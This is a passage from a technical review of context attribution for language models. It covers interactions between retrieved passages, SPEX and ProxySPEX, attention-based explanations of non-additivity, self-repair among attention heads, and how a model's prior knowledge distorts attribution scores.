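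SPEX recovers only part of what the additive model misses. For HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 127 sentences, it explains 10 of the missing 47 percentage points. The other 37 must come from coefficients that are too small or too numerous for it to find, so the assumption that a few sets matter holds only in part. The smallest gain is 4 points, on DROP paragraphs of 256 to 511 words. SPEX's explanations are still short, averaging 73 coefficients in the longest HotpotQA contexts, which is no more than a full list of single scores would need.

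Most of the benefit seems to come from pairs of sentences. In the two middle HotpotQA groups, a model with a term for every pair does about as well as SPEX. For contexts of 16 to 31 sentences, adding a term for every set of three raises R² to 0.72, above SPEX. Larger sets matter more in the shortest contexts, where R² rises from 0.63 with pairs to 0.77 with sets of three and 0.84 with sets of four. The number of terms limits this approach in longer contexts, since 100 sentences have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

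The figure of 0.87 for those short contexts is less impressive than it looks, because eleven sentences have only 2,048 subsets. A budget of 16,128 runs is more than enough to measure every subset and know v exactly. The additive model's 0.38 is still informative, because a weighted sum could not do much better even with complete data.

Part of the shortfall may come from the scale. Kang and colleagues measured log-perplexity and told the model to keep its answers as short as possible, so some of the apparent redundancy may be due to the ceiling on log-probability. Fitting the same subsets in log-odds would show how much of the interaction remains.

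### Which pieces of context interact

For one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. An exhaustive search would have had to check 341,376 triples. Across HotpotQA, the ten strongest interactions from SPEX also overlapped more with the annotated sentences than those from two competing methods that enumerate sets of up to three sentences.

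The three-way result does not prove that the model combined three steps, because a three-way Fourier coefficient cannot distinguish a chain of steps from three copies of a fact. If three passages worth G are useful only together, their coefficient is −G/8, and it is also −G/8 if they are exact duplicates. The pairs within the set distinguish the two cases, since each pair has a coefficient of +G/8 when the passages are useful only together and −G/8 when they are duplicates. Overlap with the annotations shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but not how those sentences are related.

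The other interactions in the same study are between words or parts of an image. In a version of the trolley problem altered so that the trolley moves away from the people on the track, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SPEX found a four-way interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the combination matched the familiar version of the problem too closely. In a photograph of a dog with a basketball, different parts of the dog were redundant, while the dog and the ball were synergistic for the answer "A dog playing with a basketball".

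### Finding interactions with fewer runs

Tens of thousands of runs per answer are too many for most uses. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number in *ProxySPEX* by using a further regularity. When a set of inputs has a large coefficient, the smaller sets inside it usually do too. To measure this, they took the sets with the largest coefficients for each input and calculated what share of the subsets formed by removing one member also had coefficients among the largest. This share averaged above 80% across 20 film reviews and across 20 image-caption pairs.

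They did not report this rate for retrieved passages, but there is reason to expect a similar pattern. Among exact duplicates, or among passages useful only together, all non-empty sets have coefficients of the same size, so a large coefficient for a triple always comes with equally large ones for its pairs and single members. The pattern would break if the answer depended on whether the number of passages present was odd or even, but it is hard to think of an ordinary question where it would.

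ProxySPEX runs the language model on random subsets and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results, which are small decision trees that each correct the errors of those before it. A tree that splits on whether passage 1 is present and then, in one branch, on whether passage 2 is present can represent an effect of the pair as well as the effects of each passage. ProxySPEX can compute a tree's Fourier coefficients exactly from its branches, without running the language model again. In tests on reviews and captions, keeping about 200 coefficients was enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

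Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, the same kind of additive fit that ContextCite uses. For n inputs, they allowed 2, 4, 6 or 8 times n · log₂ n runs, which is 768 to 7,168 runs for HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences. Averaged over reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and captioned images, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO's. The gap grew with the number of runs because LASSO soon stopped improving. On the reviews and captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs.

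They also used each method to choose the inputs whose removal would change the output most. Removing the sets ProxySPEX chose had over 20% more effect than removing those LASSO chose. SPEX beat LASSO only on film reviews, because it had too few runs on the other three datasets. An investigator limited to a few hundred runs may therefore get more from an additive fit than from an interaction method that needs more data. ContextCite's 32 runs are far fewer than the numbers at which SPEX or ProxySPEX showed an advantage.

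The clearest examples of redundancy and synergy in *ProxySPEX* come from training images for a classifier, where near-identical photographs were redundant. The paper has no comparable list of interacting sentences for HotpotQA. The evidence that interactions improve prediction on this benchmark is therefore stronger than the evidence about which relations between sentences produce those interactions.

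### Whether small higher-order terms imply additivity

In a different line of work, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) starts from the full prompt and examines what follows if the complicated terms of v are small. It gives each passage a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. At 0 the passage is fully present, at 1 it is completely excluded from the model's attention, and values in between weaken it. Since v is then a smooth function of the weights, one can expand it into a constant, linear terms such as w₁, quadratic terms such as w₁² and w₁w₂, and higher-order terms.

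Let ‖Tᵣ‖ be the overall size of the coefficients of degree r, computed as the square root of the sum of their squares. Liaw and colleagues call v stable if

‖Tᵣ‖ ≤ α(B)/Bᵣ for every B > 0 and every degree r ≥ 1

where Bᵣ stands for B to the power r, and α(B) does not grow with the length of the prompt. The coefficients of high degree must then shrink quickly. Under this assumption, Liaw and colleagues prove that an algorithm can estimate all the leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε, using a number of model evaluations of the order of √log(1/ε)/ε. This number does not depend on how many passages there are. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do substantially better.

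Their evidence for the assumption comes from one prompt, which contains twelve short news items and asks what colour a new ceramic coating turns when heated. Only the seventh item contains the answer. Using Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers kept this item in place and estimated the size of the coefficients for the other eleven. The size fell at each step from degree one to degree four. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and intend them as a proof of concept.

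Even a steep fall would not make the contributions nearly additive. Take two exact duplicates worth G, and suppose that

v = v(full prompt) − G · w₁ · w₂

All coefficients above degree two are zero, so v is stable. Yet removing either passage alone leaves v unchanged, while removing both lowers it by G, so their effects are as far from additive as those of two passages can be. The proof that the algorithm is close to optimal uses functions of the same type, with quadratic terms and no linear ones.

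A value function can also have large coefficients on high-degree terms and still be perfectly additive for ordinary removals. A term such as w₁² involves only one passage, and it equals w₁ whenever that passage is either fully present or fully absent. To learn about additivity from such an expansion, we would have to separate the terms that mix passages from those that don't. The test prompt would also need passages that could plausibly interact. Eleven irrelevant news items, with the only useful one held fixed, are unlikely to include duplicates or steps in a chain.

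### What changes when a passage is removed

All these results depend on how the investigator removes passages, and some of the interactions in v may come from the removal itself. Deleting a passage shifts the later text and shortens the prompt, and length alone can affect the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B answered HotpotQA and Natural Questions more accurately when given only the highest-scoring sentences, so the remaining text must have been lowering its accuracy.

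If every irrelevant sentence did a fixed amount of harm, a weighted sum would account for it with small negative weights. But if the total harm grew with the square of the number of sentences, v would contain a term −c · |S|², which gives every pair of sentences an interaction of −2c, even if the two are unrelated. A context of 98 sentences would then have 4,753 of these interactions, too many and too small for a method like SPEX to find.

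Deletion can also change what the remaining text means. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example of three sentences: John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the second sentence changes the referent of "he" from Charlie to John. The same dependence occurs in one of their HotpotQA examples, which asks for an artist who worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. For Llama-3-70B, the highest-scoring sentence, at 7.96, begins "It was released" and gives the date. The sentence before it, which names the album, scores 4.88. The date is of little use without the name, so the two sentences probably interact. If the text were split so that both fell in a single passage, there would be no interaction between them to measure.

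Titles add another interaction to the HotpotQA results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep a document's title only if at least one of the document's sentences remains. This makes the sentences partly redundant, because any one of them preserves the title. In a document with four sentences, random sampling removes the title in one run out of 16.

Placeholders avoid some of these problems. For example, replacing words with placeholders keeps the prompt at roughly its original length. But a paragraph with half its words replaced is unlike almost anything in a model's training data, so the model's behaviour on it may be a poor guide to how it processes the original. This is a particular concern for the DROP results. The pronoun problem also remains, since the model cannot tell from a placeholder whom "he" refers to.

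The attention weights that Liaw and colleagues use offer a third option. Setting a passage's weight to 1 has the same effect as deleting it, except that every other token keeps its original position. Running the same subsets with both this method and ordinary deletion would isolate the effect of the shifted positions.

### Half-empty prompts and nearly full ones

The choice of subsets matters as much as the method of removal. When each of 98 sentences is kept with probability one half, almost every subset contains between 34 and 64 of them. A leave-one-out score compares all 98 sentences with 97 of them, and random sampling almost never produces subsets that large. A surrogate that predicts the effects of random removals well may therefore be wrong about the full prompt that the user submitted.

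Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that additivity fails when many sentences contain the same information, and they advise users to check the surrogate on a few held-out ablations. Suppose that five sentences state the fact behind the answer. A random subset has a 1/32 chance of leaving out all five. There is a 36% chance that none of ContextCite's 32 subsets will do so, in which case those subsets will provide no evidence that the answer depends on any of the five. A check on ten further subsets would miss the problem 73% of the time.

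How well an additive model appears to fit also depends on the weight given to different subsets. Kang and colleagues predicted the effects of random removals from HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 127 sentences. An additive model fitted to random subsets reached an R² of 0.53. Estimated Shapley values, which give more weight to nearly empty and nearly full contexts, scored −0.31, worse than always predicting the average. Some of that difference may be error in estimating the Shapley values, but if v were additive, both sets of scores would be the same and would predict perfectly. In a related comparison, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that weighting all subsets equally identified more damaging sentences than Shapley weighting did, especially with few runs.

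An investigator can use this sensitivity to test whether v is additive. If each passage stays in the prompt with probability t, the best additive fit gives passage i the weight cᵢ(t), its expected marginal contribution from the second section. If v is additive, fits with t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 should give the same weights. For the first section's duplicates, each passage's weight would fall from 2.4 to 0.56, and for the two-step question it would rise from 2.4 to 3.92.

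## Evidence from the architecture and from inside the model

Ablations show that passages interact, but not what in the model causes the interaction. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built around an operation called attention. Attention makes the effect of each token depend on which other tokens are present. Few experiments directly test how much this matters for whole passages.

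### How attention makes passages compete

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. In a head, each position computes a score sⱼ for every token j it can see, converts the scores into weights, and uses them to average a second set of vectors called values:

weight on token j = exp(sⱼ) / (sum of exp(s) over all visible tokens)

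This formula is called the softmax. The weights always sum to one, so removing a passage redistributes its weight among the remaining tokens in proportion to the weights they already had.

In an invented example, each passage is a single token, and the last position of the prompt attends to the question, two duplicate passages and an irrelevant passage. exp(s) is 4 for each duplicate and 1 each for the question and the irrelevant passage. At full weight, a duplicate would raise the answer's log-odds by 10, while the question and the irrelevant passage contribute nothing, so the head raises the log-odds by 10 times the combined weight on the duplicates.

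| Passages in the prompt | Weight on the duplicates | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both duplicates and the irrelevant passage | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| One duplicate and the irrelevant passage | 0.67 | 6.7 |
| Irrelevant passage only | 0 | 0 |
| Both duplicates only | 0.89 | 8.9 |
| One duplicate only | 0.80 | 8.0 |

Removing one duplicate from the full prompt raises the weight on the other from 0.40 to 0.67, so the output falls by only 1.3. Removing both lowers it by 8.0, and the interaction I is −5.3. The interaction comes entirely from the division in the softmax and does not depend on the texts repeating each other. Two passages with different evidence for the same answer would produce the same numbers.

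The irrelevant passage also interacts with the others. Removing it raises the output from 8.0 to 8.9, because it was taking up weight, but removing it changes nothing if neither duplicate is present. Its interaction with one duplicate is −1.3 when the other duplicate is absent and +0.4 when it is present.

The size of these effects depends on how much weight the removed passage had. Let a be that weight, P the passage's part of the head's output and U the part from everything else. Removing the passage multiplies U by 1/(1 − a), so

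drop in output = P − U · a/(1 − a)

If a is small, the last term is nearly zero, and removing the passage lowers the output by about P, whatever else is in the prompt. Suppose exp(s) for the question were 91 instead of 1. Removing one duplicate would then lower the output by 0.38, and removing both would lower it by 0.80, only 4% more than the sum of the single removals. When a head gives most of its weight to text that stays in the prompt, such as the question, the passages' contributions add up almost exactly, even if the passages are duplicates.

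### A theorem about exact additivity

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a single-layer transformer cannot represent an additive function of its tokens. The function F in their proof is the log-odds from a text classifier, such as one that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Additivity would mean that

F = b + the sum of w(t) over all tokens t in the text

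with a fixed baseline b and a fixed weight w for each word.

The proof uses a text made of one token repeated k times. All k scores are equal, so each copy gets a weight of 1/k. The k values are also equal, so their average is the same vector for every k. The rest of the layer depends only on this average and on the token the classifier reads, which is also the same for every k. The output for two copies must therefore equal the output for one. But an additive function gives b + w for one copy and b + 2w for two, so the token's weight w must be zero. Even if a token's weight may depend on its position, the only additive functions a transformer can represent are constants and functions of the first token alone.

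The result also covers transformers with several heads and several layers. If all positions hold identical vectors before a layer, they hold identical vectors after it, so the argument applies to each layer in turn. However, the proof assumes the model has no positional embeddings, which encode each token's position in the text. With them, a model could in principle distinguish two copies from three.

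Leemann and colleagues argue that this makes little difference in practice. For the result to be additive, the part of the layer after attention would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and the number of texts grows exponentially with length. This argument is weaker than the proof because it relies on a limit to how many arbitrary input–output pairs a network can memorise, and an additive function is not arbitrary. In the invented example above, dividing the head's output by the weight on the question gives 80 with both duplicates, 40 with one and 0 with neither, whether or not the irrelevant passage is present. If a later part of the network learned this one division, the result would be exactly additive.

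The theorem therefore rules out exact additivity over the set of all texts, which includes texts made of a single repeated word. A RAG prompt always contains a question, and ablating n passages produces only 2ⁿ contexts. The theorem does not show whether v is additive on those contexts and gives no minimum size for the error, so additive scores could still predict most ablations well.

Leemann and colleagues also trained transformers with positional embeddings, including BERT and GPT-2, on artificial texts in which the true log-odds were a sum of word weights. They tested the models on texts that repeated the word "perfect", which had a weight of 1.5. The models' log-odds should have risen by 1.5 with each repetition but stayed almost constant, and adding layers did not help. A simple network without attention learned the sum fairly well. The training texts averaged 15 words drawn at random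 from a vocabulary of ten, so the models would almost never have seen one word repeated throughout a text. The test therefore partly measures how the models extrapolate, although their error has the form the proof predicts.

### Two scores for each token

As a replacement for additive scores, Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate called SLALOM, which keeps the softmax. It gives each token a value v(t) and an importance s(t), and predicts

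F = sum of α(t) · v(t), where α(t) = exp(s(t)) / (sum of exp(s) over all tokens in the text)

The value is the output the model would give for the token on its own, and the importance determines how much the token counts relative to other tokens. In one film review, the word "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so almost any other word could override it. A transformer can represent any function of this form.

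To test SLALOM, the researchers removed up to ten tokens from a text and predicted how the classifier's output would change. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the best competing method, whose scores they summed. But in a test that used only the ranking of the words, SLALOM did no better than estimated Shapley values. The second score therefore mainly helps predict the size of an effect.

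SLALOM can represent redundancy but not the synergy in a two-step question, where two passages may help only when combined. Its output is a weighted average, so two passages together can never score higher than the better of the two alone. It also scores individual tokens and, as its designers note, does not cover the meaning of phrases or sentences, so it could not simply replace passage scores.

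### How attention can produce synergy

A transformer can produce synergy through the scores sⱼ themselves. Each score is computed by multiplying a query vector from the position being updated with a key vector from token j. After the first layer, the query may contain information from one passage and the key may contain information from another, so the score depends on both. For the question about the weather in the capital of Suvsambil, an early layer could add the name Savrak to the question's vectors, and a later head could use it to attend to the passage about Savrak's weather.

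Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence for a simpler version of this in *The Intrusion Pathway*. After the sequence A B … A, an induction head promotes B, the token that followed A last time. They replaced the first A with an unrelated token, left B in place, and measured each head's direct contribution to B, meaning how far the head's output points in the direction that raises B's logit. In the five models tested, the typical induction head's contribution fell to between −1% and 4% of its original level. A second group of heads, which copy tokens from the context more freely, kept 7–26%.

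For an induction head, the earlier A and B are almost purely synergistic, because B contributes almost nothing without the A before it. But A and B are neighbouring tokens, which would nearly always fall in the same passage, and the experiment measured the output of single heads rather than v. It shows that attention can make the contribution of one piece of text depend on another, but not that models answer two-step questions this way.

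### What an irrelevant sentence changes

*The Intrusion Pathway* is mainly about why irrelevant text makes a correct answer less likely. In one example, putting "Computers are useful." before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. In an additive account, the added sentence would have a fixed negative contribution and the original prompt's contribution would stay the same.

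To find out where the loss arises, Kukreja and colleagues chose twenty heads in each of five open models. They looked for heads that attended to an irrelevant prefix and contributed less to the correct answer when it was present, and excluded those most involved in reading helpful text. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, they could split it exactly into the part from the prefix and the part from everything else. The table shows the average change in the heads' direct contribution to the correct answer's logit when a short irrelevant prefix is added. The last column is the difference between the other two.

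| Model | Total change | From the prefix | From all other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | −0.32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | −0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | −2.91 |

The total falls partly because of how the researchers selected the heads, though they measured the fall on different questions from those used for the selection. The more informative finding is that the prefix itself contributes almost nothing for or against the correct answer, while the rest of the prompt contributes less than before. This interaction between the prefix and the question contradicts the additive account.

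Much of the loss may have little to do with the prefix's content. The difference in support for the correct answer shrank considerably when the baseline was neutral filler of the same length instead of the bare question. Ablations that delete passages have the same problem because they also change the prompt's length.

Competition for attention accounts for only a small part of the loss in these heads. The short prefix took up between 9 and 25 percentage points of their attention, but between 8 and 11 of those points came from the marker at the start of the text, which contributed little to the answer. To test this explanation, Kukreja and colleagues left the prefix in place and multiplied the contribution of all other text by 1/(1 − a), where a is the prefix's share of attention, which cancels the dilution. The log-probability of the correct answer changed by between −0.002 and +0.14, depending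 on the model and prefix, whereas the prefixes had lowered the answer's logit by an average of up to 1.9. Log-probabilities and logits are different scales, and other heads may matter more, but restoring the lost weight in these heads did not restore most of the support for the answer.

A broader intervention had a larger effect. The researchers replaced the last-position outputs of all attention heads in the middle third of the layers with the outputs from a run without the prefix. This recovered 41–90% of the lost logit in four of the five models. In the fifth, Qwen, short prefixes raised the logit, and for long prefixes the replacement recovered nothing. Yet preventing the same heads from attending to the prefix raised the logit by at most 0.17, so most of the prefix's effect on them must be indirect. A likely route is through the question's tokens, which can attend to the prefix in earlier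 layers and may carry different information by the time these heads attend to them.

If passages affect each other by this route, their order matters. In models that generate text, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. An earlier passage can therefore change the vectors of a later one, but not the other way round. Both passages can still affect the question's vectors if the question comes last.

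Similar interference occurs in prompts that resemble RAG. Kukreja and colleagues used simple factual questions to select about ten heads in each of four models, then blocked the last position from reading the context through those heads. Across four benchmarks, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. On HotpotQA, where they added unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs to the two supporting passages, it recovered 48.5%. These tests measure accuracy, so they do not give the interaction between any two passages. Other prompts in the study contain a helpful sentence, an irrelevant one, both, or neither. These are the four contexts needed to compute I, but the researchers used them to compare edits to the model instead.

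### Backup heads and self-repair

The clearest case of redundancy inside a language model is among its components rather than in its input. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier research had identified three attention heads that help copy the correct name, Mary, to the output, and eight backup heads that take over when those three are removed. With no heads removed, the correct name's logit is on average 2.57 higher than the other name's.

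Removing the three main heads lowers this margin by only 0.28, while the backups' direct contribution to it rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so the single removals greatly underestimate the joint effect, as they do with duplicate passages. Both studies of heads measure logits, so the ceiling on log-probability cannot explain these results.

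Researchers call this compensation "self-repair". To check that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and held the backups' outputs at their values in the undamaged model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response to the removal helps keep the answer stable.

The researchers describe a perfect backup with a formula that also describes two exact duplicates. Let q be 1 if the main component is present and 0 if not, and let a do the same for the backup. Their joint contribution is proportional to

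q + (1 − q) · a = q + a − q · a

This equals 1 if either component is present, and the coefficient of the pair is −1. Removing the backup from the undamaged model has no effect, and neither does removing an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues prove that a score cannot distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component if it uses only the component's activity, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone, all measured in the undamaged model.

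Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures how much the effect of removing a head grows once the main heads are gone. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for a ranking based on removing each head alone. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, matched for how much they disrupted the output, the figure dropped to 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of particular heads rather than to general damage. A version that used only the interactions between pairs of heads reached 93%, which suggests that interactions among larger groups add little to the ranking.

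The same study also examined the role of layer normalisation, which rescales each position's vector to a standard size before further processing. Because of this rescaling, removing one contribution can change the scale of all the others. When the researchers kept the scaling factors fixed, the backups retained about 80% of the growth in their effects, so normalisation accounts for some of the measured interaction, but most of it has another cause.

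These are parts of the model, not passages. Removing a passage leaves every head working, so the experiment does not show that self-repair compensates for missing text. The evidence for backups in other circuits is also weaker. The growth in a head's effect correlated positively with the repair it carried out in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### When internal effects do add up

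Some internal effects are close to additive. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few learned components called features. A feature may correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical property. The features add up to the vector by construction, apart from a reconstruction error, but the model's later layers may not respond to them additively.

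The experiment resembles fitting a linear surrogate to random removals of passages. For each prompt, the researchers took the 16 most active features at one layer and removed random subsets of them, keeping everything else in the vector fixed. They fitted a weighted sum to 256 of these subsets and tested it on another 128. They measured the share of the variance that the weighted sum did not explain, or 1 − R².

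This share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but it was often small. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was about 2%, which corresponds to an R² of 0.98. Across 18 of the combinations, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.978 using single features alone and 0.996 after adding terms for pairs. The best additive fits to HotpotQA sentences had a lower R², between 0.38 and 0.53.

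Two results help explain why the additive model fits so well here. Ma and colleagues point out that effects add up exactly if the rest of the network responds linearly to the tested changes, and any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range. When they removed only half of each feature's contribution, the additive model fitted better in eight of nine settings. It also fitted better in late layers, where less computation remains, than in early layers in eight of nine comparisons. Deleting a passage is a much larger change, and its effects go through every layer. We therefore expect passages to be less additive than features near the end of the network, although the study did not test passages.

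Larger changes to the features can also break additivity. In another test, researchers added 16 published feature directions to Llama-3.1 8B in different combinations and measured the combined effect on 1,400 exam questions. A weighted sum of the directions' effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, and including terms for pairs of directions reduced this to 39%.

R² depends on the model and also on how the investigator divides up the vector, just as it depends on how an investigator splits a text into passages. When Ma and colleagues split the same total contribution along randomly rotated directions instead of learned features, the additive model fitted worse in all 18 comparisons. In the Mistral example, the unexplained share rose from about 2% to 12%.

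### Which mechanisms explain interactions between passages

None of these studies measured the interaction between two retrieved passages and then removed a suspected cause to see whether the interaction disappeared. The prefix experiments come closest, because they show by intervention that adding text changes how much the model draws on the rest of the prompt. But in those experiments the added text was irrelevant, and the rest of the prompt was a question, often one the model could answer from its parametric knowledge. Two passages that both support an answer may interact differently.

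Softmax competition occurs in every attention head, but we don't know how much of the interaction between passages it causes. The effect was small in the heads where Kukreja and colleagues cancelled it. Matching between queries and keys is a plausible cause of synergy in two-step questions, and it works for neighbouring tokens in induction heads. Self-repair is only an analogy for now, because the experiments damaged the model instead of removing text.

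We would expect a negative interaction between duplicate passages in almost any system that reads well, so observing this interaction is not evidence for a particular mechanism.

A more direct test would start with pairs of duplicates whose interaction is known. An investigator could remove one or both copies while keeping the attention weights on the remaining text at their values from the full prompt, so that no token takes over the missing weight. In the invented softmax example, the output would then be 8.0 with both copies, 4.0 with one and 0 with neither, and the interaction would vanish. If the interaction in a real model also nearly vanished, competition for attention would be its main cause. If it stayed about the same, the cause would lie elsewhere, for example in later layers that respond less to a fact they already represent. Fixing the scaling factors of layer normalisation in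 the same way would separately measure how much they contribute to the interaction.

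## Tests of what the model already knows without the passages

An investigator can remove every copy of a fact from the prompt, but if the model also learned the fact in training, the knowledge in its weights acts as another copy that remains during every ablation.

Suppose that a passage and the model's memory are each enough for an answer worth G. If the investigator could switch memory off, the value would be 0 with neither source and G with either or both, as for two duplicate passages. But memory is always on, so the value is G with or without the passage. The passage therefore scores zero whether the investigator adds it to an empty prompt, removes it from a full one, or averages its effect over the prompts in between. Adding one of two duplicate passages to an empty prompt would show that it contains the needed fact, but that test fails here because the model can already answer from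 memory.

### How the baseline limits the scores

In this invented example, the same passage brings the answer to the same probability in two models, only one of which already knows the fact:

| | Fact unknown | Fact known |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the passage | 0.001 | 0.80 |
| Probability with the passage | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gain in log-probability | 6.86 | 0.17 |
| Gain in log-odds | 9.85 | 1.56 |

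Shapley values add up to v(D) − v(∅). Since v is a log-probability and cannot exceed zero, their total is at most −v(∅), which is 6.91 for the first model and 0.22 for the second. Even if the second model's prompt held ten supporting passages, their Shapley values would total at most 0.22. A single leave-one-out or Banzhaf score cannot exceed v(D) − v(∅) either, as long as no passage makes the answer less likely. Log-odds have no such limit, but the passage still scores 84% lower in the model that knows the fact.

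Parametric knowledge also hides interactions between passages. The duplicates in the report's first example had an interaction of −4.6. If the model already gave the answer a probability of 0.80, v might be −0.22 with neither copy, −0.08 with one and −0.05 with both, and the interaction would be only −0.11. The passages would look nearly additive because they could raise v only slightly.

What a model learned in training can also replace one step of a two-step question. If a model has learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it needs only a passage about Berlin's weather to answer a question about the weather in the German capital. The passage naming the capital then scores near zero, and the synergy between the two passages disappears. Tests that use invented places and events, such as those by Nematov and colleagues and by Ross and colleagues, avoid both problems.

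### Teaching a model the facts

It is hard to delete a fact from a model, but further training can add one. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on cybersecurity documents and compared each model with its original version. The original version had to get the documents' facts from the prompt, unless it had learned them earlier, while the fine-tuned version also had them in its weights. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions asked without context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

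The benchmark has 1,987 questions, each with six segments of text. Three segments come from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents the researchers kept out of training. GPT-4o selected all six for their relevance to the question and then joined them into one continuous text.

The researchers tested four attribution methods. ContextCite, AttriBoT (Liu and colleagues' fast approximation to leave-one-out) and TracLLM all use changes in the answer's log-probability. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the most influential parts, judging each by its effect when added alone and when removed. TokenShapley instead compares the model's internal vectors for the answer with those for the context.

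After fine-tuning, the scores from the three log-probability methods shifted downwards, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. Trinh and colleagues show this in charts of the score distributions but don't report the average drop, so its size is less clear.

The researchers compared each method's ranking of the segments before and after fine-tuning using rank-biased overlap, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places. The overlap was between 0.34 and 0.56, depending on the method and model. With the same settings, two random orders of six segments would score about 0.33 on average, so the least consistent methods did hardly better than chance.

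New knowledge may not be the only cause of the reordering. The study had no control model fine-tuned on unrelated text, and some segments can stand in for each other. In the original Qwen3-32B, the segment that ContextCite ranked first recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from the full context when used alone, but removing it lost only 7% of that gain. Its interaction with the other five segments was therefore about −50% of the full gain. Small changes in a model can easily reorder segments this interchangeable.

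Trinh and colleagues also extended the four methods to label each segment's source as the weights or the context. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they counted a segment as context if it received at least a sixth of the total positive score. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they compared the segment's score, as a fraction of the highest score, with how well the model could answer unaided. They tested these rules on questions that only the fine-tuned model could answer without context. TokenShapley on Llama did best, with 52% of labels correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

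Redundancy could explain this failure. A model that can state an answer from memory needs neither the segments it saw in training nor unseen segments that support the same answer. The scores of both groups should therefore fall, leaving little difference between them for a rule that identifies training text by its lower scores. The experiment is good evidence that the scores do not reveal which text a model was trained on, but weaker evidence about whether they can distinguish an answer read from the passages from one recalled from memory.

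### Detecting answers that came from memory

Abbas and colleagues tested that distinction more directly by editing the passages to replace the value in the model's answer, usually a date, with a false one. They labelled the claim as coming from the passages if the model then gave the false value, and as coming from memory if it repeated the original value. When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered "June 29, 1967". When they gave 1866 for the Seljuk Empire, it still answered 1037 and cited two of the edited passages.

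These labels are accurate only if the researchers edit every copy of the value. An early version of the experiment left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could still read the original date there. After the researchers corrected this, the share of claims that Qwen2.5-7B seemed to make from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The researchers then checked whether attribution scores could predict the labels for five sizes of Qwen2.5 and for Llama-3.1-8B. If removing the passages barely lowers a claim's probability, one might expect the claim to have come from memory. They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more memory-like than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

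| Score | AUROC across six models | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Largest leave-one-out drop | 0.541–0.667 | 0.61 |
| Removing the whole context | 0.619–0.751 | 0.70 |
| Change in entropy at the disputed value | 0.697–0.877 | 0.79 |

ContextCite, tested only on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 ablations per claim, scored 0.507. Its 95% interval, 0.413 to 0.605, includes both the score expected from guessing and the 0.541 that leave-one-out scored on the same model.

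Removing the whole context probably does better than leave-one-out because no other passage remains to supply the fact. But the model can still draw on its memory, so a small drop is still ambiguous. Abbas and colleagues add that deletion removes support for every possible value at once, whereas their edit makes the model choose between two values.

The token-level contrast in the last row also removes the whole context, but measures the effect only where the disputed value appears. A sentence may have a dozen tokens but only one that carries the date, so averaging over the sentence dilutes the change. Abbas and colleagues measured the entropy at that token. Entropy is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few options and high when it spreads it widely. If the entropy hardly changes when the passages are removed, the model was already confident without them.

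This result depends on knowing which value to examine. When the researchers instead scored every number in the answer and took the largest change, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

### Knowing a fact and using it

Even the token-level contrast mostly measures the model's prior knowledge. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the disputed value for 220 of 425 claims. It still followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases and repeated the original value in the other 29. Among the 205 values it could not produce unaided, it kept the original in six.

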